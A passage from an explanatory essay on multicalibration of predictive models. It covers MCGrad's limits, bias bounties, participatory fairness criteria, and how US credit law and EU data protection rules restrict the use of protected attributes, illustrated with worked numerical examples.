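Suppose 500 people have a score of 2%, but 5% of them have the outcome. The error is 4.8 times what chance would produce, so it is almost certainly real. But the group is too small for its own leaf, so the tree must combine it with at least 520 other people. If the others' scores of 2% are correct, the leaf's outcome rate is about 3.5%. Moving everyone's score to that rate would leave the 500 people's scores 1.5 points too low and make the others' 1.5 points too high. Later trees can undo part of this by grouping the same people with different neighbours. But no tree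 can correct the 500 alone until their scores reach about 4.2%, when their Hessian totals 20.

Users of Meta's public code have to set the minimum of 20 themselves. Without it, a group with a score of 2% needs only 160 people, but it would have about three expected outcomes, and a correction based on so few is mostly noise. Whoever sets the minimum has to weigh the risk of missing real errors in small groups against the risk of creating new ones.

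Few teams are likely to consider this choice. Tax and colleagues found that engineers at Meta would adopt a multicalibration method only if it took little effort, and that they often saw tuning as complex and risky. The paper's default settings are those that, in a search over 35 of Meta's own datasets, gave the lowest average Multicalibration Error without ever worsening the log loss or the precision-recall measure. This is a sensible way to find settings that work for most models, but a hospital may care about much smaller groups than Meta does.

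### When the correction stops

MCGrad adds rounds of trees only while the average log loss on held-out data keeps falling. If a group makes up a share b of the data, has a score of f and has an actual rate of r, correcting its scores lowers the average loss by

b × [r ln(r/f) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − f))]

For the 500 people above, the part in brackets is about 0.016. If the data set has 100,000 people, b is 0.005, and a perfect correction would lower the average loss by 0.00008. Suppose one round fully corrected these people's scores but overfitted slightly elsewhere and raised the average loss of the other 99,500 people by 0.0001. The total loss would rise, so MCGrad would discard the whole round. If the group had 5,000 people with the same error, the gain would be ten times as large and MCGrad would keep the round.

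If the team instead uses the Multicalibration Error to decide when to stop, small groups count for more, but the team then has to name the groups or let the software generate them.

### No priority for any group

The trees choose splits only by how much each would reduce the loss, so they treat a legally protected group like any other part of the data. The last column below applies LightGBM's formula to two groups of loan applicants who all have a 20% predicted chance of default:

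| | People | Actual rate | Outcomes above prediction | Value of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 60 | 400 | 30% | 40 | 40²/64 = 25 |
| People who applied by phone | 10,000 | 22.5% | 250 | 250²/1,600 = 39 |

If the tree has room for only one of these corrections, it will correct the error for the phone applicants, although the error for the older women is four times as large. Later trees may correct the error for the women if the process doesn't stop first. A team that considers the women more important could give their records more weight or add a column that marks them, but both require naming the group.

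The method also doesn't produce a list of groups that an auditor could use. Ten rounds with the default settings create up to 4,700 leaves (94 trees per round, with five leaves each). The leaves overlap, and each makes only a small change to the scores. Someone who has to show a regulator how the model treats women over 60 must define that group and test the model on it separately.

The documentation for MCGrad (2026) lists functions that report a calibration error and a p-value for each segment, its word for a group. A p-value is the probability of seeing an error at least that large if the model were perfectly calibrated. If an auditor tests 1,000 generated groups and flags every p-value below 0.05, a perfectly calibrated model will produce about 50 false alarms. With 12 named groups, the expected number is 0.6. A short list of named groups therefore makes each result easier to interpret,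 even if the method that corrected the scores never used that list.

### Outcomes that are recorded wrongly

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it can't reveal that the records are wrong. Suppose 250 of a hospital's 1,000 rural patients later need emergency readmission, but 100 of them go to a different hospital nearer home. The first hospital records only 150 readmissions. If its model correctly gives the rural patients a score of 25%, MCGrad will measure an error of 10 points and lower their scores towards 15%. This will reduce the Multicalibration Error but make the predictions less accurate.

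Naming rural patients as a protected group would not help either, unless it led someone to ask where those patients go in an emergency. Pfohl and colleagues explain that when bias enters through how people define, collect or measure data, a model can predict the recorded outcomes accurately and still misjudge the real ones. Nobody can detect this error from the same data without knowing something about how the bias arose.

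People missing from the data can have a similar effect. Suppose the data include every patient who returned but only half of those who didn't. A true return rate of 25% will then look like 40%. If this happens in every group, a given score still means the same risk in each, but the scores are too high. If it happens in only one group, a score of 40% means a 25% risk for that group and a 40% risk for everyone else, and the model still passes every calibration test on the available data.

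Comparing a model's performance between groups can mislead even when the data are good. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model usually performs differently for different groups, because their risks and characteristics differ. Suppose everyone in one group has a 5% risk, everyone in another has a 50% risk, and the model gives both groups the right score. Its mean squared error is 0.0475 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, because outcomes are harder to predict when the risk is near 50%. The model could equalise the errors by giving the first group a score of 50%, which is ten times its actual risk.

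Calibration within groups avoids this mistake, since the right scores pass the test in both groups. But a model can be calibrated without being good, as when the lender gave everyone in a community the community's average score. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about what causes the differences between groups and choose comparisons that control for those causes.

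### Naming groups only for testing

Someone who prefers to list features has two good replies to these objections. First, a team can still name groups when it tests the model, and changing the list at that stage takes little work because the test needs only the scores, the outcomes and the new membership rule. If a law moves an age limit from 60 to 62, the team can change one line and rerun the test without retraining the correction. Second, the feature-based method also corrects errors that nobody thought to look for, as it did for the unspecified groups in Meta's benchmark.

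The first reply works well as long as the model passes the test. If the model fails for a group, the team may have to add a column for that group or collect more data, but it doesn't have to do this for groups that pass. The test data must also include enough members of each group. With only 100 of the 500 people from the earlier example, the error would be 2.1 times the noise level instead of 4.8. A team that keeps adjusting its model until it passes the same test will gradually fit the model to the test data.

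A regulator, an outside researcher or a member of an affected group could name the groups for a test instead of the engineers who built the model.

### Bias bounties

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a similar system for models. Anyone can submit a group for which the model does badly, together with a better model for that group. The better model is necessary because some groups, such as photographs of partly covered faces in face recognition, are hard for any model.

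The organiser checks each submission on data that the participants can't see:

1. Measure the group's share of the population.
2. Measure how much the new model lowers the average loss within the group.
3. Multiply the two numbers, and accept the submission if the product reaches a set threshold.
4. Use the new model for members of the group and keep the old one for everyone else.

We can apply this to the 1,000 hospital patients who all had a score of 0.30, using squared error as the loss and a threshold of 0.002. Each row compares a submission with the original model. The last row covers a group of 20 patients, half of whom return.

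| Group | New score | Share | Drop in squared error | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.0056 | 0.00225 | Accept |
| Under 65 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | Reject |
| 20 patients | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | Reject |

The product is the amount by which the submission lowers the loss for the whole population. The loss can't fall below zero, so the organiser can accept only a limited number of submissions. If the rewards are proportional to the improvement, their total cost also has a known limit. But the rule rejects the group with the largest error because that group has only 20 members, so the rule favours large groups, much as MCGrad's stopping rule does.

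The organiser also needs a lot of hidden data to be sure of its decisions. With at most U submissions, a target improvement of ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ, the paper's guarantee requires about

65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

records. If ε and δ are both 0.05, this is 6.7 million records for 10,000 submissions and 9.1 million for a million submissions. Extra submissions therefore add little to the requirement, but a smaller ε adds a great deal. With ε at 0.05, the threshold is 0.0375. Since the loss per person is at most 1, a group with less than 3.75% of the population could never qualify. These are worst-case requirements, and a bounty could run on less data without the guarantee.

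A new submission can also make predictions worse for a group that an earlier one helped, because groups overlap. The system then uses the past version of the model that worked best for the earlier group. The order of submissions can still matter. Globus-Harris and colleagues introduced the same 11 demographic groups in two orders to a model that predicted employment in New York. The overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rate for Black residents differed by 6.5 points.

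The same paper compared naming groups with an automatic search over features. On income data from 13 states, introducing the 11 named groups one at a time gave them an average error rate 1.8 points lower than the search did. The search did better for five of the groups, including Black people, women and young people. The advantage of naming is small, and the paper suggests doing both.

A larger trial gives little reason to think that a bounty will find the groups that matter most. In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) had 139 students in 45 teams improve a model that predicted income in the southern United States. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs of groups and models, nearly half of them from one team that automated its search. The system accepted 20 of these pairs. The combined model's error was only about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's own model.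 The team that finished fifth had ignored subgroups and submitted models for the whole population. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the framework gives participants no guidance on where to look.

Real bounties have mostly relied on human judges or tests of participants' own models. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programmes, all run by American organisations. Twitter ran the first in 2021, on its image-cropping tool, and was the only company in the survey to open its own AI to a public bias bounty. Its judges gave higher scores to harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, objected that this discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people.

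Most of the winners in these programmes had technical backgrounds. The US Defense Department's contest was open to the public and required no coding, but a security professional won it, partly by showing that a chatbot discriminated against pregnant women. Kucenko and colleagues also describe a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties. One concern discussed there was that bounty participants would have to reveal their identity, and the resulting paper argued that bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them.

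### Asking the people affected

Affected people can also help set the criteria without entering a contest. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* asked 18 people with no AI training to judge a model that rated credit as good or bad, using 20 features from a well-known German data set of 1,000 people. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first explained what fairness meant to them. Researchers then showed them eight existing measures of fairness and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. Participants chose the features, divided each feature's values into protected and unprotected groups, and set the amount of unfairness they would accept.

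The participants produced 47 criteria, and 13 of the 18 wanted to protect people on grounds beyond the usual legal ones. Some chose people with more than two dependants, and one chose unskilled workers. Another protected applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers using this data set usually protect only the younger group. Most participants tried to imagine other people's disadvantages, while five drew on their own. One of the five said a lender had rejected them because they were an immigrant.

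These are groups that a team could easily miss by starting from a list of legal attributes. But the researchers recruited participants through a university, the participants' average age was 31, and the study covered only credit. Its eight measures did not include calibration within groups, so a team can use the study to find groups to test, but it doesn't show that the participants would have chosen to test calibration. Some of the groups would also be too small for MCGrad, since a leaf of 160 people is 16% of a dataset with 1,000 records.

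The study also doesn't show how to combine the criteria of people who disagree. One participant wanted the model to receive each applicant's gender but give it no influence, while another wanted to exclude gender from training altogether. A team that also applied the second rule to the correction couldn't give MCGrad a gender column, which is the most direct way to find and correct errors for women.

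## What if the protected features are missing or may not be used?

A team that wants its scores calibrated for women has to know who is a woman, whether it writes a membership rule or lists sex as a feature. It needs this information to fit the correction, to test the result and usually to score each new person. For example, the hospital's correction replaces 0.30 with 0.25 or 0.375 depending on the patient's age, so the hospital can't correct that score if the age is missing.

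### Measuring an error and setting a score

Suppose a lender's model gives each of 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, but 90% of the 500 women repay and 70% of the 500 men do. The lender can measure this error with only a table of outcomes by sex, which can come from someone who plays no part in lending decisions.

To remove the error by calibrating on sex, the lender has to give women a score of 0.90 and men a score of 0.70. A man and a woman who are otherwise identical then get different scores. If the lender requires a score of 0.75, it accepts the woman and rejects the man. Calibrating on a protected feature therefore means scoring people by that feature, even when the purpose is to make the scores right for each group. Laws and company policies often allow a lender to use the feature to measure errors but not to score people.

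### Why companies lack the data

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all the practitioners described lack of access to demographic data as a significant barrier to fairness work. Nearly every company that collected its own data had data on gender and age, and often used it to look for bias. Few companies outside hiring, health care and parts of finance had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias.

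The participants gave several reasons:

- **Privacy law.** Few thought European law banned the collection of racial data outright, but their companies usually preferred to avoid the risk.
- **Liability.** A company that finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it may have produced evidence for a lawsuit.
- **Reputation.** One participant expected users who already distrusted the company to ask why it wanted to know their race.
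- **Refusal.** When a social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, most said no. They worried about what the company would then stop showing them.

Hospitals often need demographic data for treatment anyway, and American employers collect sex and race for the EEO-1 form. In finance, participants described a separate compliance team that tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. The engineers never see the data on race. This keeps race out of the scores but leaves the engineers with little idea of what to fix.

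Andrus and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own professional contacts, and the interviews predate the legal changes of 2026. Later research still starts from the same problem. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) write that data on sensitive groups are often incomplete or unavailable because privacy rules restrict access or because nobody thought the data necessary.

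### American credit law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates what American lenders may ask and how they may use the answers. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* allows a lender to request any information, with some exceptions. The main exception, stated in a parallel Federal Reserve rule reproduced by LegalFix, is that a lender may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless it is conducting a self-test of its own compliance. But mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must collect race, ethnicity and sex, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*.

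A lender that has the data may still not be allowed to score people by it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows lenders to consider any information they obtain, as long as they don't use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* adds that a lender may not judge creditworthiness by information it could not lawfully request or may use only for a self-test.

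| Lender | Data on race and sex | Can it measure errors by group? | Can it set scores by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lender | Must collect them | Yes | No |
| Other lender running a self-test | May collect them for the test | Yes | No |
| Other lender without a self-test | Usually may not ask | Only by guessing | No |

Age is a partial exception, since some credit-scoring models may use it. But applicants aged 62 or over have special protection, so a correction that lowered their scores because of their age would be a problem even if it made the scores more accurate.

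In 2026, the CFPB also reduced the incentive to measure. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2012) had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The current version states that the Act provides for no such test. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A second rule narrowed the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans (KPMG, 2026). Neither change lets a lender use sex or race to correct a score.

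A lender that finds the 10-point error for women therefore has to look for a permitted feature that explains it. If women repay more often because they tend to have lower debts, and the model ignored debt, adding it could correct the scores of both sexes. If no permitted feature explains the difference, the error will remain.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The annotated text of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* lists these categories as data about race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genes, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone.

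Age and sex are not on the list, so a European team can use them under the ordinary privacy rules. Discrimination law may still bar the team from using them to score people. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally contained a narrow exception that let companies developing AI systems process special category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring. The European Commission proposed a wider exception in November 2025. In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities asked that such processing still be allowed only when "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review.

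Lawmakers kept those words but extended the exception to many more organisations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The exception now also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and systems that are not high-risk. One of the regulation's examples is a tool that scores applications for public permits. The extension allows these organisations to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

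Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet conditions that include the following:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use, protects the data and lets only authorised people see them.
- No other party gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
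- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the new law weakens or complicates the safeguards on such data. But the remaining conditions still make it hard to use the data in MCGrad. A correction that splits on ethnicity needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the model is in use, whereas the deletion rule seems to be written for a one-off repair. Article 4a doesn't directly address this case, and discrimination law still applies.

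The strict necessity requirement also seems easier to meet for a team that names a group. A team that suspects its model of underrating Roma applicants can explain why it needs ethnicity data, while one that wants to list ethnicity, religion and health in case one of them matters has a weaker explanation. The ban on access by other parties would also make it hard to run a bias bounty on such data or give them to an outside auditor.

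These rules may change again. In July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the EU's data and privacy laws was still pending, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Guessing who belongs to a group

When an organisation lacks data on a protected feature, it can use a proxy, a guess made from other data. The financial institutions in the study by Andrus and colleagues inferred race from surname and address, following the CFPB's practice. This method relies on census tables, which would become outdated if the Census Bureau stopped asking about race.

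Guessing protected features raises legal and ethical problems. Participants who worked in hiring strongly opposed it, and others worried about privacy and dignity. In Europe, a guess may also count as special category data, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this category includes data that indirectly reveal sexual orientation. An American lender that deliberately scored people by their guessed sex would probably face the same objection as one that used their actual sex, so proxies are safer for measuring errors than for setting scores.

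Bharti and colleagues show how much a proxy can reveal about the error for the real group. Their method needs two sets of data, which can describe different people. One contains features and outcomes but not the attribute, and the other contains features and the attribute but not outcomes. The second set is used to build the proxy and to find its error rate e, the share of all people it puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary. The result is

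error for the real group ≤ error for the proxy group + min(e, √(MSE × e))

MSE is the model's mean squared error. Each group's error is again its total gap between scores and outcomes, weighted by the share of the population affected.

The formula works because the real group and the proxy group differ only in the people the proxy misclassifies. Each of them can change the total by at most 1, so together they can change the population average by at most e. If the model predicts well, most people's errors are smaller than 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the other limit, √(MSE × e).

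We can try this on the lender's 1,000 applicants. Suppose a proxy guesses sex correctly for 80% of the women and 80% of the men, and that its mistakes are unrelated to repayment. Of the 500 people it labels as women, 400 are women and 100 are men, so 430 repay (86%). Of the 500 it labels as men, 370 repay (74%). If the lender calibrates on the proxy, it replaces the score of 0.80 with 0.86 and 0.74:

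| | People | Actual rate | Error at 0.80 | New score | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled as women | 400 | 90% | 10 points too low | 0.86 | 4 points too low |
| Women labelled as men | 100 | 90% | 10 points too low | 0.74 | 16 points too low |
| Men labelled as men | 400 | 70% | 10 points too high | 0.74 | 4 points too high |
| Men labelled as women | 100 | 70% | 10 points too high | 0.86 | 16 points too high |

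The average error falls from 10 points to 6.4, but the scores get worse for the 200 people whose sex the proxy guessed wrongly.

The formula's upper limits are much higher than the real errors. Before the correction, the error for the proxy group is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, the MSE is 0.16 and e is 0.20. The upper limit for women is therefore 0.03 + √(0.16 × 0.20), or about 0.21, while the real error is 0.05. After the correction, the limit is about 0.18 and the real error is 0.032. Since women are half of the applicants, a limit of 0.18 still allows their scores to be wrong by an average of 35 points. The actual average is 6.4 points, but the lender can't tell that from the formula.

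Bharti and colleagues tested the method on three datasets by hiding an attribute and building proxies from the remaining features. The table shows the highest upper limit for any group when the model was a decision tree.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Examples of proxy error rates | Limit before correction | Limit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, California | Race | White women 0.122; Black women 0.027 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
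| Public health insurance, California | Sex | Women 0.079; Black women 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Race and sex | White patients 0.092; women 0.027 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The limits fell substantially, but calibrating on a proxy can't make the proxy more accurate. In the income task, the proxy for white women had an error rate of 0.122, so the limit for that group can't fall below 0.122 unless the model's MSE is lower. The proxy's error probably accounts for most of the remaining limit of 0.13. For two other models of the X-ray data, the limits were already 0.11 and 0.12, and further correction barely changed them.

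The results guarantee little for small groups. Errors are weighted by group size, so a limit of 0.13 guarantees nothing for a group that makes up less than 13% of the population. A low proxy error rate can also mislead. If a group makes up 2.7% of the population, a proxy that never puts anyone in it has an error rate of only 0.027, the same as the proxy for Black women in the income task. The formula also assumes that the proxy makes mistakes equally often among the model's users and among the people on whom its developer tested it.

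### When the predictor can't see the group

Suppose a lender has perfect data on sex for fitting and testing its model, but the law forbids it to use an applicant's sex to set the score. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) gives an example of this situation in which no predictor that the law permits can be multicalibrated.

There are two equal-sized groups and two types of case. The predictor can see the type but not the group, and both groups have the same mix of types. With 800 people, the outcomes are as follows:

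| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Type B | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Total | 100 of 400 (25%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |

A score of 0.50 for everyone is right overall and for each type, but it is 25 points too high for group 1 and 25 points too low for group 2.

No other scores can do better for both groups. To be right on average, the scores would have to average 0.25 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2. But the two groups' average scores must be equal, because people of the same type get the same score and the groups have the same mix of types. Moving that shared average closer to 0.25 moves it further from 0.75, so at least one group's scores must be wrong by 25 points or more on average, even with more data of the same kind.

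This error can look smaller when it is spread across several score ranges. Haghtalab and colleagues check each score range separately and weight the error by the share of the population affected. If everyone has a score of 0.50, the weighted error is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for each group. Suppose the predictor instead randomly assigns type B cases a score of 0.30 (30% of them), 0.50 (40%) or 0.70 (30%). With three equal score ranges, the largest weighted error in any range falls to about 0.053, although each group's average is still wrong by 25 points.

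Haghtalab and colleagues call a predictor that hedges in this way "odd and undesirable". They propose a different standard, under which any two people with the same chance of belonging to each group must get the same score. The standard also allows an error as large as the worst group's average error under the best permitted predictor, plus a small tolerance. In the example, this allowance is 0.125, and a score of 0.50 for everyone meets the standard. If the visible features fully explain the differences between the groups, the allowance is zero.

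The example is extreme because the visible features reveal nothing about the group. In real data they usually reveal something, and part of the difference in outcomes may disappear once the model uses them. But the example shows why a lender that is allowed to measure an error may still be unable to remove it. The lender needs new information that it may lawfully use, or it has to allow for the error when it makes decisions.

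### When outcomes are missing instead

Sometimes a team knows who belongs to a group but has only weak labels, which give partial information about the members' outcomes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate and correct multicalibration error from such labels.

One form of weak label is a random sample of people known to have had the outcome, together with a sample of the whole population whose outcomes are unknown. If the overall outcome rate π is known, the average of Y − f(X) for a group, counted over the whole population, is

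π × (group's share of the known cases) − (average over everyone of the score, counting non-members as 0)

Suppose the hospital knows that 30% of its patients return, but has identified only a random 100 of those who did. Of these, 50 are 65 or older. Older patients make up 40% of all patients and have a score of 0.30, so the error is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.30 = +0.03, the same as the hospital found earlier with complete records. To calibrate within score ranges, the hospital applies the same formula to each range separately.

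The method can also work with two samples that contain no individual outcomes, provided the share of people with the outcome is known in each and differs between them. In tests on four tabular datasets, the estimates from both kinds of weak label were mostly close to those from complete labels. A third kind, which uses only people with the outcome and an estimated probability for each, was less reliable. Corrections based on weak labels often reduced the error, though ordinary Platt scaling was a strong alternative.

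The known rates have to be right. If the hospital believed that 33% of its patients returned, the estimated error for older patients would be 0.045 instead of 0.03, and the hospital would raise their scores too far. Futami and Ishida name this dependence as a main limitation, along with the restriction to yes-or-no outcomes. The known cases must also be a random sample of all cases. The method therefore wouldn't work for the hospital whose rural patients return to a different hospital, because its records of returns would include too few rural patients.

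It also doesn't help when an attribute is missing. The calculation above requires the age of every patient in both samples, so a hospital that had never recorded age couldn't do it.

### Which approach loses more

A missing column is a bigger problem for a search over features than for someone who has named the protected groups. Someone who has named women as a protected group can build a proxy for them, measure how often it is wrong and calculate an upper limit on the model's error for women, though that limit is often too loose to be useful. They may also be able to collect the attribute for a test sample alone. Without the column, a search over features can find only stand-ins for it, and the output doesn't show which group a stand-in represents.

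The scores may be no worse. If the lender gave MCGrad the columns from which the proxy guesses sex, the trees could find the same two sets of applicants, with repayment rates of 86% and 74%. They would then produce the same scores as the proxy and harm the same 200 people. But the lender would not know that the split was related to sex, or how much of the error for women remained. When an error depends on the visible features and not the hidden attribute, the search may work almost as well without that attribute. In the experiments with language model judges, MCGrad removed most of the position error on the largest dataset even though trees couldn't identify the position groups.

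If the law forbids scoring by an attribute, neither approach can use the most direct correction. Searching over features carries a further risk, because the trees can still pick up the information in a removed column from other columns. In the health insurance data, Bharti and colleagues removed sex but kept a column for whether someone had given birth in the past 12 months, which predicted sex well. A tree could split on that column and change women's scores even though nobody decided to score people by sex.
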